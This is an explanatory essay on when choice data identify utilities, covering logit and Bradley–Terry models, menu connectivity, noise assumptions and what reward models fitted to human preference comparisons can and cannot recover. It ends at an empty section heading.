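# When choices among several options identify the chooser's utilities

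## Utilities, menus and the meaning of identification

People's choices are a main source of evidence about what they value. Economists use records of purchases, journeys and votes to estimate how much people care about price, time or policy. AI developers fit a reward model, which scores a system's outputs, to people's choices among candidate answers, and then train the system to score well. Both infer preferences from choices. But two different sets of preferences may predict exactly the same choices, and then more data of the same kind can't show which set is right. The study of when this happens is called identification.

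### From choices to utilities

A commuter can get to work by train, bus or bicycle. Each of these is an option, and the set available on a given morning is a menu (many papers call it a choice set or a slate). The commuter picks exactly one option from the menu, though not the same one every morning. People reverse a substantial fraction of their choices when asked again minutes or days later (Strzalecki, 2025, *Stochastic Choice Theory*). The basic datum is therefore a choice probability, the long-run share of times a person picks an option from a given menu. Suppose that with all three options available the commuter takes the train with probability 0.6, the bus with 0.3 and the bicycle with 0.1.

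A utility is a number that represents how much a person values an option. In a random utility model, every choice maximises utility, and choices vary because utilities vary. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) distinguishes two readings of this variation. On the individual reading, one person's preferences shift with something the observer cannot see, such as a bad night's sleep. On the population reading, preferences differ from person to person. The shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 could come from one commuter whose preferences shift or from a thousand commuters with fixed preferences, 600 of whom always take the train. An observer who sees only the pooled shares cannot tell which.

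The workhorse of the field is the logit model, in which choice probabilities are proportional to the exponential of utility:

P(x | menu) = exp(u_x) / (sum of exp(u_y) over every option y on the menu)

For menus of two, this model is the Bradley–Terry model, and its extension to full rankings is the Plackett–Luce model. It is convenient to work with in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two options' choice probabilities in the same menu. The denominators cancel, so the log-odds of x against y are u_x − u_y. For the commuter, the log-odds of train against bus are ln(0.6/0.3) = ln 2, about 0.69, and those of bus against bicycle are ln(0.3/0.1) = ln 3, about 1.10. If the bicycle's utility is set to zero, the bus has utility 1.10 and the train 1.79. The exponentials of these utilities are 1, 3 and 6, and dividing each by their sum gives back the original shares.

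Setting the bicycle's utility to zero was arbitrary. Adding 5 to all three utilities multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so the shares don't change. The shares therefore determine logit utilities only up to an added constant. Analysts fix this constant by convention. Some set one option's utility to zero, while Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, make the utilities sum to zero. Economists call such a convention a normalization, and Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts it as free if no quantity of interest depends on it. Fixing the constant is free in this sense when the question is which option a person prefers, by how much, or how often they will pick it.

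It can stop being harmless when the level of utility matters. Lewbel's example is a model of choices over time: fixing the utility of "none of these" at zero in every period assumes that doing without is equally good in every period, which is a real claim about preferences. Nor do two commuters' logit utilities show which of them is better off, since each set comes with its own free constant. (The unit in which utility is measured is a separate problem, and it turns on the assumption about noise.)

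The logit model also carries a strong assumption about menus the commuter has not yet faced. If the log-odds of train against bus are u_train − u_bus whatever else is on offer, then the odds must be two to one on every menu that contains both. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Formally, for any two menus A and B that both contain x and y,

P(x | A) / P(y | A) = P(x | B) / P(y | B)

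Among random utility models, only the logit satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as Seshadri and colleagues note. IIA implies that the commuter takes the train with probability 2/3 on a morning when the bicycle has a puncture.

### What it means for preferences to be identified

Econometricians use more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification, which Lewbel reduces to one idea. A quantity is identified if it can have only one possible value, given a model (the assumptions about how the data arise) and everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal. In the study of choice, such data would reveal the choice probabilities on the observed menus.

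Two sets of preferences are observationally equivalent if they give the same choice probabilities on every observed menu. A quantity is identified if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent sets of preferences. The identified set contains all the preferences that fit the choice probabilities equally well. If it has only one member, the data and the model together determine the preferences. The identified set for a single quantity contains all the values that quantity takes across those preferences.

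The punctured bicycle example shows how much the inference depends on the model. Suppose an observer has seen only the full menu and wants to know the train's share once the bicycle is gone. If nothing links behaviour on one menu to behaviour on another, any share between 0 and 1 fits. Seshadri and colleagues give an example with observed shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, where a model in which options affect one another's appeal allows every set of pairwise probabilities. Under a random utility model in which preferences do not depend on the menu, choices on train and bus mornings stay the same. Only the bicycle's tenth can be reallocated, so the train's share is between 0.6 and 0.7. Adding IIA fixes it at 2/3.

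Partial identification is the branch of econometrics that studies such intervals. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains that the analyst should first find the identified set from the data alone, then add assumptions and report how each one shrinks it. She also cites the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl, who in 1950 warned researchers against choosing a model because it makes the quantity they want identifiable. Their warning applies to the commuter, because the figure of 2/3 is more precise than the interval from 0.6 to 0.7 only if the observer assumes IIA, and one menu provides no evidence for IIA.

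Identification can also hold for some true preferences and fail for others. Global identification means that it holds whatever the true values turn out to be. Generic identification is weaker and allows exceptions, provided that they form a set of measure zero, as a line has zero area within a plane. Lewbel suggests imagining that nature draws the true values at random, with all values equally likely. Under generic identification the probability of drawing an exception is zero. (There is also local identification, which rules out rival values only in the neighbourhood of the true one.)

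The difference matters for a population made up of two types of people, each type following its own logit model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that such a population is generically identified, up to the labelling of the two types, from menus of three when there are at least four options and from menus of two when there are at least five.

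They also give an exception for menus of two. Suppose half the population attaches weights (exponentials of utility) of 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 to five options, and the other half attaches 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, 1. In every pair, the two halves' preferences cancel, so each option is chosen exactly half the time. The same is true of a second population in which half the people have weights 2, 1/2, 1, 1, 1 and the other half have 1/2, 2, 1, 1, 1. People who like option one also like option two in the first population but dislike it in the second. No amount of pairwise data can distinguish these populations from each other or from one in which everyone is indifferent between all five options.

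Zhang and colleagues regard such cases as pathological and think that analysts may reasonably assume them away. That seems right for exact balance, but near-balance between opposed groups is much less unusual and causes its own problems with finite data.

### Unlimited data and finite data

Koopmans, who coined the word "identifiability" in 1949, wanted to separate two problems. The first, which estimation deals with, arises from the variability of finite samples. The second concerns the limits "to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject" (quoted in Basse and Bojinov, 2020, *A general theory of identification*). Identification analysis deals only with this second problem, so it takes the choice probabilities as known exactly.

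The commuter's log-odds illustrate the gap. The true train-against-bus log-odds are 0.69, and the standard error of the estimate falls from about 0.22 after 100 mornings to about 0.02 after 10,000. The observer learns nothing about the added constant, however many mornings they watch.

Software often returns a definite number even for an unidentified quantity. Seshadri and colleagues add a penalty on large values when choices leave their model's parameters undetermined, which selects the smallest of the equally good solutions. This is a sensible way to get usable predictions for the kind of menu in the data, but the parameter values then depend partly on the penalty, so readers should not treat them as measured preferences.

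Weak identification, as econometricians call it, falls between these two problems. The quantity is just barely identified, and at realistic sample sizes the usual standard errors are a poor guide to the true uncertainty. A two-type population close to the balanced one above is a plausible example. A proof of generic identification therefore does not guarantee that a given dataset will yield good estimates.

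### The perturbation test

A simple test detects most failures of identification. Given preferences u that reproduce the observed choice probabilities, the test is whether there is a nonzero change d such that the model still allows u + d, and u + d gives each option the same probability as u does on every observed menu. If such a d exists, the data cannot identify u. Identification is global if no such d exists for any u the model allows, and generic if one exists only for a set of u of measure zero. u can include parameters other than utilities, such as the strength of one option's influence on another or the share of the population that holds each ranking, and d is then a change in those.

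The test is lopsided. A single d is enough to prove failure, whereas proving success means ruling out every d there could be, and for their two-type populations Zhang and colleagues needed algebraic geometry and computer algebra to do it. The task is far easier when log-odds are linear in the parameters, meaning that each one is a weighted sum of them. The weights then form a table, the design matrix, with a row for each log-odds. For the commuter's full menu it looks like this:

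| Log-odds | Observed value | Weight on u_train | Weight on u_bus | Weight on u_bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train against bus | ln 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bus against bicycle | ln 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If we call this matrix G, the log-odds are Gu. After a change d they become G(u + d) = Gu + Gd, which equals Gu exactly when Gd = 0. The changes that satisfy this equation make up the null space of G. A change preserves the log-odds exactly when it preserves the probabilities, since exponentiating the log-odds on any menu and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the probabilities. In the commuter's case, the first row of G requires d_train = d_bus and the second requires d_bus = d_bicycle, so the null space consists of equal shifts to all three utilities. The logit model therefore leaves only the harmless constant undetermined here.

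Seshadri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model with context effects, in which each option on the menu may raise or lower the appeal of every other option. With n options the model has n(n − 1) parameters. They prove that the data identify these parameters up to a constant exactly when the design matrix has rank (the number of linearly independent rows) n(n − 1) − 1. Three options therefore give six parameters and require a rank of five. A single menu of three options supplies only two independent log-odds, so the null space has four dimensions, and the constant accounts for only one of them.

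Something similar holds for populations described by the share of people who hold each ranking, where the choice probabilities themselves are linear in the shares. Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, show that when choices from every menu are observed, the identified set consists of all distributions formed by adding a change from a fixed space to the original distribution, provided no share becomes negative.

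In both models, the space of undetectable changes depends on which options and menus are offered, not on what people chose. An analyst can therefore work out what a survey will fail to identify before anyone answers it.

### What remains identified when the preferences are not

Some features of u may be identified even when u itself is not. Changing u by d changes the weighted sum w·u by w·d. If w·d = 0 for every d in the null space, so that w is orthogonal to that space, the sum has the same value in all observationally equivalent models. For the commuter's utilities, the weights in w must add up to zero, so the difference between the train and bus utilities is identified but the average of the three utilities is not.

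The usual textbook definition of identification requires different parameter values to produce different distributions of data, and it applies only to the full list of parameters. Basse and Bojinov define identification for any function of the parameters. For given data, the function is identified if it has the same value in every model that produces those data.

Adding prices to the commuter example shows how this is useful in practice. Suppose the train takes 20 minutes and costs £2, the bus takes 40 minutes and costs £1, and the bicycle takes 70 minutes and costs nothing. Choices follow the logit model, and the utility of each option is −a times the minutes minus b times the pounds. An observer who sees only choices between train and bus, with odds of two to one for the train, has one equation, 20a − b = ln 2. Raising a by 0.01 and b by 0.2 leaves the equation true, so the observer can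 identify neither a nor b.

But 20a − b is identified, and so is any multiple of it. If a new express were 40 minutes faster than its rival and cost £2 more, the observer could predict odds of four to one in its favour without knowing a or b. The value of an hour to the commuter, 60a/b, is not identified. If we assume that the commuter dislikes paying (b > 0), we can conclude only that an hour is worth more than £3.

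When the observer sees the full menu, with the original shares, the bicycle adds a second equation, 30a − b = ln 3, which removes the ambiguity under these assumptions. Subtracting the first equation gives 10a = ln 1.5, so a is about 0.041, b is about 0.118, and an hour is worth about £21.

Richer and more realistic models of choice make the chooser's utilities ambiguous again. The ambiguity can come from unobserved menus, the assumption about noise, context effects, and differences between people that are lost when choice probabilities are pooled. It can also come from choosers overlooking options and making mistakes.

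## One fixed utility per option: which menus are enough

Suppose that the logit model is exactly right, that each option has one fixed utility, and that the observer knows the choice probabilities on every menu people have faced. Then whether the utilities are identified depends only on which menus people faced. If people choose among films on Fridays and among restaurants on Saturdays, their choices show how much they like each film compared with the other films, and each restaurant compared with the other restaurants, but not whether they would give up the best film for the best restaurant.

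### Blocks of options

Since the log-odds of x against y equal u_x − u_y on every menu that contains both, choices reveal utility differences and nothing else. A menu of m options has only m − 1 independent differences, because the rest follow by subtraction. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, pick a reference option on each menu and record how every other option differs from it. For the menus {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, with a and d as the reference options, this gives the following design matrix:

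| Log-odds | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b against a | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c against a | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e against d | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| f against d | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the same number t to the utilities of d, e and f doesn't change choices from either menu. The utility differences within {d, e, f} stay the same, and {a, b, c} contains none of these options.

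Suppose people choose a, b and c from one menu with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and d, e and f from another with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Up to a common factor, the exponentials of the utilities are 5, 3 and 2 for a, b and c, and 6k, 3k and k for d, e and f, where any positive k fits the data perfectly. If k is 0.01, people like even c far better than d. If k is 100, they like even f far better than a.

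Adding the single menu {c, d} fixes this. If people choose d from it three times out of four, then 6k/2 = 3, so k = 1 and the six exponentials are 5, 3, 2, 6, 3 and 1. The model now predicts that people will be indifferent between b and e, though nobody has chosen between them, and that they will pick a from a menu of all six options a quarter of the time.

Two options are linked if they share a menu. A block is an option together with every option that a chain of links connects to it. The dimension of the design matrix's null space equals the number of blocks.

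To prove this, let δ be a change in the utilities that the design matrix maps to zero. Each row subtracts the change in one option's utility from the change in another's on the same menu, so δ must be equal for all options on a menu. Two menus that share an option must then have the same value of δ, and so must all menus in a block, because chains of shared options link them. Conversely, any δ that is constant within each block gives zero in every row, because no row compares options from different blocks. Choosing such a δ means choosing one number per block.

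With n options in k blocks, the matrix therefore has rank n − k, and its null space has k dimensions. One dimension corresponds to adding the same constant to every utility, which is harmless. The other k − 1 are real ambiguities, so the utilities are identified up to that constant exactly when there is a single block.

Options can appear linked even when no menu connects them. *ChoiceRank* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2016) uses the traffic at each page of a website to infer visitors' preferences, treating the links on a page as a menu. The paper shows a small network in which a visitor can get from any page to any other by clicking. Two of the pages still form a separate block, because no page links both to one of them and to a page outside the block, so visitors never choose between the two parts of the site.

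A new menu of m options can merge at most m blocks into one. Connecting 100 options therefore takes at least 99 pairs, 33 menus of four, or one menu of all 100. With n options, the full menu is enough on its own because it supplies n − 1 log-odds for the n − 1 unknown utility differences, and under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) the odds between any two options are the same on every smaller menu that contains both.

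A design with only enough menus to identify the utilities cannot test the model. Any positive shares on a single menu fit some set of utilities, so no result could count against IIA. The same is true of the menus {a, b, c}, {d, e, f} and {c, d}, which together give five rows and a rank of five. Adding the menu {a, f} would give a sixth row, and the model already predicts odds of five to one in favour of a on that menu. Any other odds would refute the model, which could happen if an option's appeal depends on what else is on the menu.

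Software still returns utilities after such a refutation. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited data a Bradley–Terry fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears. The fitted utilities then depend on which comparisons the analyst collected. In a simulation where no Bradley–Terry model could fit exactly, the estimates from 131,072 comparisons came close to this closest model, but the predicted choice probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the model was correct.

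### Utilities built from features

Analysts often compute utilities from features, such as the commuter's minutes and pounds, instead of estimating a separate utility for each option. If φ_x lists the features of x and w lists their weights, then u_x = w·φ_x, and the log-odds of x against y are w·(φ_x − φ_y). The rows of the design matrix are then feature differences within menus. Changing the weights leaves the log-odds within every menu the same if the change is orthogonal to every row, so the weights are identified exactly when the within-menu differences span the feature space.

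*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a minimal example in which choices don't identify all the utility weights. Two options have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so choices between them identify the weight on the second feature, but the weight on the first could be anything.

Choices also can't identify the value of a feature that never varies within a menu. Suppose people choose holiday flats, and each menu contains only Lisbon flats or only Oslo flats. The choices can't identify the value of being in Lisbon, however many there are, even if half the menus come from each city. The failure is milder when two features always change together in a fixed ratio. If each extra square metre always adds £10 to the price, the choices identify only the weight on size plus ten times the weight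 on price.

Features can also make up for a missing menu. If size and price are the only features and both weights are identified, the observer can compare a flat in Lisbon with one in Oslo, even if nobody has ever chosen between them. This comparison is valid only if the city itself doesn't matter. If the observer adds the city as a feature, the choices no longer identify how flats in Lisbon compare with flats in Oslo.

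Some models give each option its own utility and add weighted features to it. Dong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, show that an option's permanent features add nothing to such a model. If the weight on a permanent feature rises by one and each option's own utility falls by the amount of that feature it has, every log-odds stays the same. Only features that change from menu to menu can have identified weights. Their example is home advantage in sport, and the order in which a screen lists two answers is another such feature.

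Suppose being listed first adds v to an answer's utility, and annotators see a listed before b, b before c, and a before c. The log-odds in favour of the answer listed first are

L_ab = u_a − u_b + v

L_bc = u_b − u_c + v

L_ac = u_a − u_c + v

Adding the first two and subtracting the last gives v = L_ab + L_bc − L_ac. Without the comparison of a and c, the observer could not separate the effect of position from the quality of the answers, even though the three answers would still form a single block.

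When the features outnumber the log-odds, the rank condition fails. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that at most s of the features matter, without specifying which. The parameters are then identified if and only if the rank condition holds for every set of up to 2s features together with the options' own utilities. The number is 2s because two rival sets of weights, each with at most s non-zero entries, can differ in up to 2s places. This can make the parameters identifiable in data such as horse-racing records, where many features may influence each result, but only if the sparsity assumption is true.

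### Reward models and prompts

The menus used to train reward models fall into a very large number of blocks. In the procedure that Zhu and colleagues describe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, developers sample a prompt, generate K answers to it, and ask a person to rank them. Each option is an answer to a particular prompt, and every menu contains answers to only one prompt, so the menus for each prompt form a separate block.

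If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits the choices equally well for any function c. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the likelihood depends only on differences within a prompt. With 50,000 prompts and a free reward for each answer, there are 50,000 undetermined constants, and only the one common to all prompts is harmless by the logic above. (Whether the others affect a system trained on the reward is a separate question.)

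A fitted reward model nevertheless scores everything on one scale, perhaps 2.1 for a medical answer and 3.4 for a poem. Comparing these two scores relies on the model's functional form. In a linear model, a feature of the prompt alone, such as being a medical question, cancels out of every difference between answers to the same prompt, so its weight is not identified. A feature such as citing a source varies between answers to the same prompt, and the linear model applies the same weight to it in every prompt. A neural network's shared parameters play a similar role, but it is much harder to see which comparisons they determine, and the starting values and any penalty in training can influence the other comparisons.

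Even the strength of a preference within a prompt can depend on the functional form. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ask whether someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes has a stronger preference about the first pair or the second. Under the logit model, we could tell from the choice probabilities. But if a dataset contains only one choice for each pair, there are no shares from which to compute log-odds, so the estimated strengths come entirely from how the model generalizes between comparisons.

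In principle, a choice between answers to different prompts would join two blocks, just as {c, d} did, and Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to such menus. The annotator would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a good diagnosis. People might not apply the same standard to that question as they do when comparing answers to the same prompt.

### Estimates that run to infinity

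With a finite number of choices, analysts usually compute a maximum-likelihood estimate, the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose twenty people face the menu {c, d} and all of them choose d. The probability of this is (1/(1 + exp(u_c − u_d)))^20, which rises towards one as u_d − u_c grows, so no finite utilities maximize it, even though the menus connect all six options.

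The twenty choices still set a lower limit on the odds in favour of d, but no upper limit. If the true probability of choosing d were below 0.86, a run of twenty would happen less than 5% of the time, so the observer can be fairly confident that the odds are at least six to one.

In 1957 the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. gave the exact condition for avoiding this in paired comparisons. For every way of splitting the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that someone chose over an option in the other group. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using arrows that run from each option to every option it has beaten. It must be possible to get from any option to any other by following the arrows.

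Maystre and Grossglauser prove the corresponding result for menus of any size. If the condition fails, the options split into groups S and T such that nobody chose an option in T from a menu that also contained one in S. Raising every utility in S by the same amount, however large, then never lowers the likelihood. Estimates of other parameters can also diverge. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), if one group of teams always plays the rest at home and always wins, the estimated home advantage is infinite.

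If one group of options always beats the rest, more choices will eventually include one where an option outside the group wins, because the logit model gives every option some chance of being chosen. But if one group is never compared with the others, more choices from the same menus can't help identify its utilities relative to theirs.

Maystre and Grossglauser prove that, for a suitable family of priors, adding a prior (a distribution over plausible utilities, chosen in advance) gives a finite and unique answer in both situations. But when blocks of options are never compared with each other, the prior alone determines the gap between them. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, instead accept estimated probabilities of 0 and 1 and use the graph of wins to complete the analysis. This seems a more honest way to report measured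 preferences, though a reward model needs finite scores.

### Nearly disconnected menus

An analyst can check Ford's condition only after seeing the choices. Bong and Rinaldo, in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), therefore look for conditions on the utilities and the comparisons under which the choices will very probably satisfy it. Their condition depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the information matrix, which measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood falls as one moves away from the true utilities. For a small change δ, the information is

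δᵀIδ = sum over menus M of n_M · Var_M(δ)

where n_M is the number of choices from menu M and Var_M(δ) is the variance of δ across its options, weighted by their choice probabilities. This is zero exactly when δ is constant on every menu, so the information matrix has the same null space as the design matrix and one zero eigenvalue per block. If there is a single block, the smallest of the remaining eigenvalues shows how close the design is to falling apart.

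Suppose an observer has a million choices from each of {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} but only ten from {c, d}, where the true odds are three to one. The standard error of u_d − u_c is about 0.73, so a typical 95% interval for the odds runs from about 0.7 to one up to about 13 to one. The two million other choices don't narrow it.

Estimation error also accumulates along a chain of comparisons. With 20 options of equal utility and 1,900 paired comparisons, an analyst could arrange the options in a line and compare each neighbouring pair 100 times. The standard error of the estimated utility difference is then 0.20 between neighbours but 0.87 between the two ends. Comparing all 190 pairs ten times each gives a standard error of 0.20 for every pair. Both designs identify the utilities, but the smallest non-trivial eigenvalue is about 80 times larger when every pair is compared.

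*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and colleagues, 2015) shows more generally how the error depends on which pairs are compared. It uses the Laplacian of the comparison graph, which is the information matrix for pairs with the choice probabilities left out. Comparing all pairs achieves the smallest possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor. Other designs match it if the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue shrinks no faster than one over the number of options. The chain doesn't meet this condition, because its eigenvalue shrinks roughly as one over the cube of that number.

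### Rankings of K answers

Ranking K answers amounts to choosing the best of K, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking therefore identifies the same utility differences as a single choice from the menu, but lets us estimate them more precisely.

Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of using such rankings when rewards are linear in known features. One maximizes the likelihood of the whole ranking. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. The pairs aren't independent, but each one follows the Bradley–Terry model. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the true reward differences for comparisons like those in the data.

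Using the whole ranking gives a smaller error in large samples. The finite-sample guarantee is worse for that method, by a factor that grows with K, but the paper suggests this is because the proof is loose. In simulations with three random features and 10 to 500 rankings, the whole-ranking method had the smaller error at K = 4, and the difference was larger at K = 9.

Small average error on the observed comparisons doesn't guarantee good decisions. Zhu and colleagues construct four answers with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Annotators compare answers one and two very many times, but answers two and three only once. Given the answers' features, these two comparisons identify every difference in reward among the four. Answer two is worse than answer three, yet it has a 27% chance of winning their only comparison. If it wins, the estimate of one weight has the wrong sign and is as large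 as the analyst's limit on the weights allows, because a single comparison is always unanimous.

A system that picks the highest-scoring answer will then usually choose one of the two worst. Its average loss stays above 0.1 no matter how often annotators compare answers one and two. Zhu and colleagues propose judging each answer by the lower end of its confidence interval. In this example, the loss then shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

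### Margin and connectivity in preference data

Pukdee and colleagues extend the eigenvalue measure to any class of reward models. For each pair of reward functions in the class, they divide how much the two differ on the training comparisons by how much they differ on the answers of interest. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all pairs. If two functions match on every training comparison but differ on the answers of interest, connectivity is zero and identification fails. With one free utility for each of m options and equal interest in all of them, connectivity equals m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the training covariance of feature differences relative to their test covariance.

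Their bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity. Whether an error reverses the order of two answers also depends on the margin, the true difference between their rewards. In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order. This raised accuracy, especially when there were few comparisons. When they varied how the rejected answers were sampled, accuracy was reliably poor at low connectivity but not always good at high connectivity.

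They then fitted linear reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
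| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, despite its smaller margins, which is what we would expect if connectivity matters. But PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF, yet slightly higher accuracy, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test. The margins are also estimates from the fitted models, since the true ones are unknown. Four datasets can't separate these influences, so the proofs and simulations are better evidence for the role of connectivity than this table.

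Connectivity depends on the model as well as the data. Pukdee and colleagues point out that allowing a richer class of reward functions can never raise it, because the worst case is then taken over more pairs of functions. If connectivity is poor for a linear model, it is therefore no better for any richer model that contains it. Good connectivity may not carry over to a more flexible network, which may be able to represent two reward functions that agree on all the training comparisons but disagree about answers that nobody has compared.

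## What the assumption about noise contributes

The logit model turns odds of two to one into a utility difference of 0.69. That number depends on the model's assumption about why people choose inconsistently.

Suppose a commuter always takes the train when it runs, the bus if there is no train, and the bicycle only if there is neither. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 predict these choices, but so do 100, 2 and 1, or 3, 2.99 and 1. Any three numbers in the same order fit the choices from every menu, so observing more menus doesn't narrow down the utilities. Consistent choices give only ordinal information, which is a ranking. Cardinal information would also show whether the step from bicycle to bus matters more to the commuter than the step from bus to train.

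To get cardinal information out of ordinary choices, analysts use the inconsistency itself. They assume that the chooser picks the option with the highest value of u_x + ε_x, where u_x is a fixed utility and ε_x is noise, drawn afresh for each option at each choice. If the noise terms are independent and all have the same distribution, then on a menu of two

P(x over y) = D(u_x − u_y)

where D is the cumulative distribution of the difference between two noise terms. The observer runs this backwards, from a share to the utility difference that would produce it. A small difference is one that noise often overturns, and a large difference is one that it rarely overturns. The choices supply the share, but the shape of D is an assumption.

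### The unit of utility

If we double every utility and every noise term, the chooser still picks the same option each time. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, states that for any menu and any noise distribution, stretching or shifting the noise changes no choice probability, provided that the utilities stretch by the same factor. In the logit model, we can write the stretch as a sensitivity parameter α, so that choice probabilities are proportional to exp(αu). Choices then identify the product α(u_x − u_y), but not α or the utility difference separately. Most software sets α to 1, which makes one unit of utility equal to about 0.78 standard deviations of the noise on a single option.

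Not knowing how noisy a person's choices are matters little when comparing that person's own preferences, because the unknown scale of the utilities cancels from any ratio of utility differences. It matters more when comparing different people. Suppose one commuter chooses the train over the bus with log-odds of 2, and another chooses the bus over the train with log-odds of 1. If their utilities are equally noisy, the first commuter's preference is twice as strong as the second's. But the first commuter's preference may be no stronger, and the log-odds may be higher only because that commuter's choices are less noisy.

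A common alternative is to set each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0. The gap between train and bus is then 0.5 for the first commuter and 1 for the second, so the first commuter's preference is half as strong as the second's. Both conventions fit every choice either commuter makes, and any average of utilities across people depends on which convention the analyst picked.

### One menu fits any noise

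Choices from a single menu provide no evidence about the shape of the noise, which is separate from its scale. Norets and Takahashi (2013), in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities*, prove that if the noise has a density, then for any choice probabilities, some set of utilities reproduces them. One menu therefore cannot refute an assumption about the noise, just as it cannot refute IIA.

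If the differences between noise terms can take any values, only one set of utility differences fits the choice shares. Suppose two different sets gave the same shares, and take the options whose utility rises most from the first set to the second. Their utilities rise relative to those of all the other options, so their combined share must rise, and the two sets can't give the same shares.

The commuter from the first section, who takes the train, bus and bicycle with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, shows how much depends on the noise. The logit corresponds to noise with a double-exponential distribution, whose cumulative form is exp(−exp(−x)). Exponential noise, with density exp(−x) for positive x, fits the same shares exactly with different utilities:

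| | Double-exponential noise (logit) | Exponential noise |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities of train, bus, bicycle | 1.79, 1.10, 0 | 1.36, 0.94, 0 |
| Bicycle-to-bus step ÷ bus-to-train step | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Predicted share of train against bus | 67% | 67% |
| Predicted share of bus against bicycle | 75% | 80% |

The ratio in the second row doesn't depend on the unit of utility, so rescaling can't reconcile the two columns. An observer who knows only the full menu can't tell whether the first step is 1.6 or 2.2 times as important as the second. The two models make different predictions for mornings without a train, so observing choices from that menu could distinguish them, but mornings without a bicycle would be nearly useless for this.

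### Chains of pairs

Suppose next that people choose a over b 75% of the time and b over c 75% of the time. Under the logit, the odds multiply, so two steps at 3 to 1 give 9 to 1, and a should beat c 90% of the time. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone instead assumed normal noise. If its variance is equal across options, a 75% share means a utility gap of 0.674 standard deviations of the noise difference. Two such gaps make 1.349, so a should beat c 91.1% of the time.

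With exponential noise, Yellott's formula for the chain gives 1 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 87.5%. The table also extends the chain to five options, a to e, each of which beats the next 75% of the time:

| Noise on each option | a chosen over c | e chosen over a |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.1% | 0.35% |
| Double-exponential (logit) | 90.0% | 1.2% |
| Exponential | 87.5% | 3.1% |

Even an observer who already knew both 75% figures exactly would need more than 5,000 choices between a and c to have a good chance of telling 90.0% from 91.1%. The choice between the first two models therefore hardly matters for close comparisons, but it matters a good deal for the rare upsets in the last column, which are about three and a half times as common under the logit as under normal noise.

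All three models assume that every pair of options is equally noisy. This is doubtful when some options are much more alike than others. A commuter choosing between two train tickets that differ only by 10p in price will take the cheaper one almost every time, which under the logit implies a large utility difference. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study models in which pair choices depend on the utility difference divided by a measure of how differentiated the two options are. In these models, a small utility difference can produce near-unanimous choice if the options are similar enough. A utility difference of 1 between similar options produces the same choice share as a difference of 4 between options that are four times as far apart, so frequency alone no longer identifies the size of the difference.

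In such a model the chain also predicts less. If the measure of differentiation behaves like a distance, so that a is no further from c than the two steps added together, then a must beat c at least 75% of the time, but it needn't reach 90%. He and Natenzon point to a robust class of findings that violate the stricter rule, on which a must beat c at least as often as in the more lopsided of the two steps, but fit the looser one. For those cases a fixed D is wrong, and so are utilities computed from it. (One source of such patterns is noise that similar options share, which belongs with the later discussion of correlated utilities.)

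### What a third option adds

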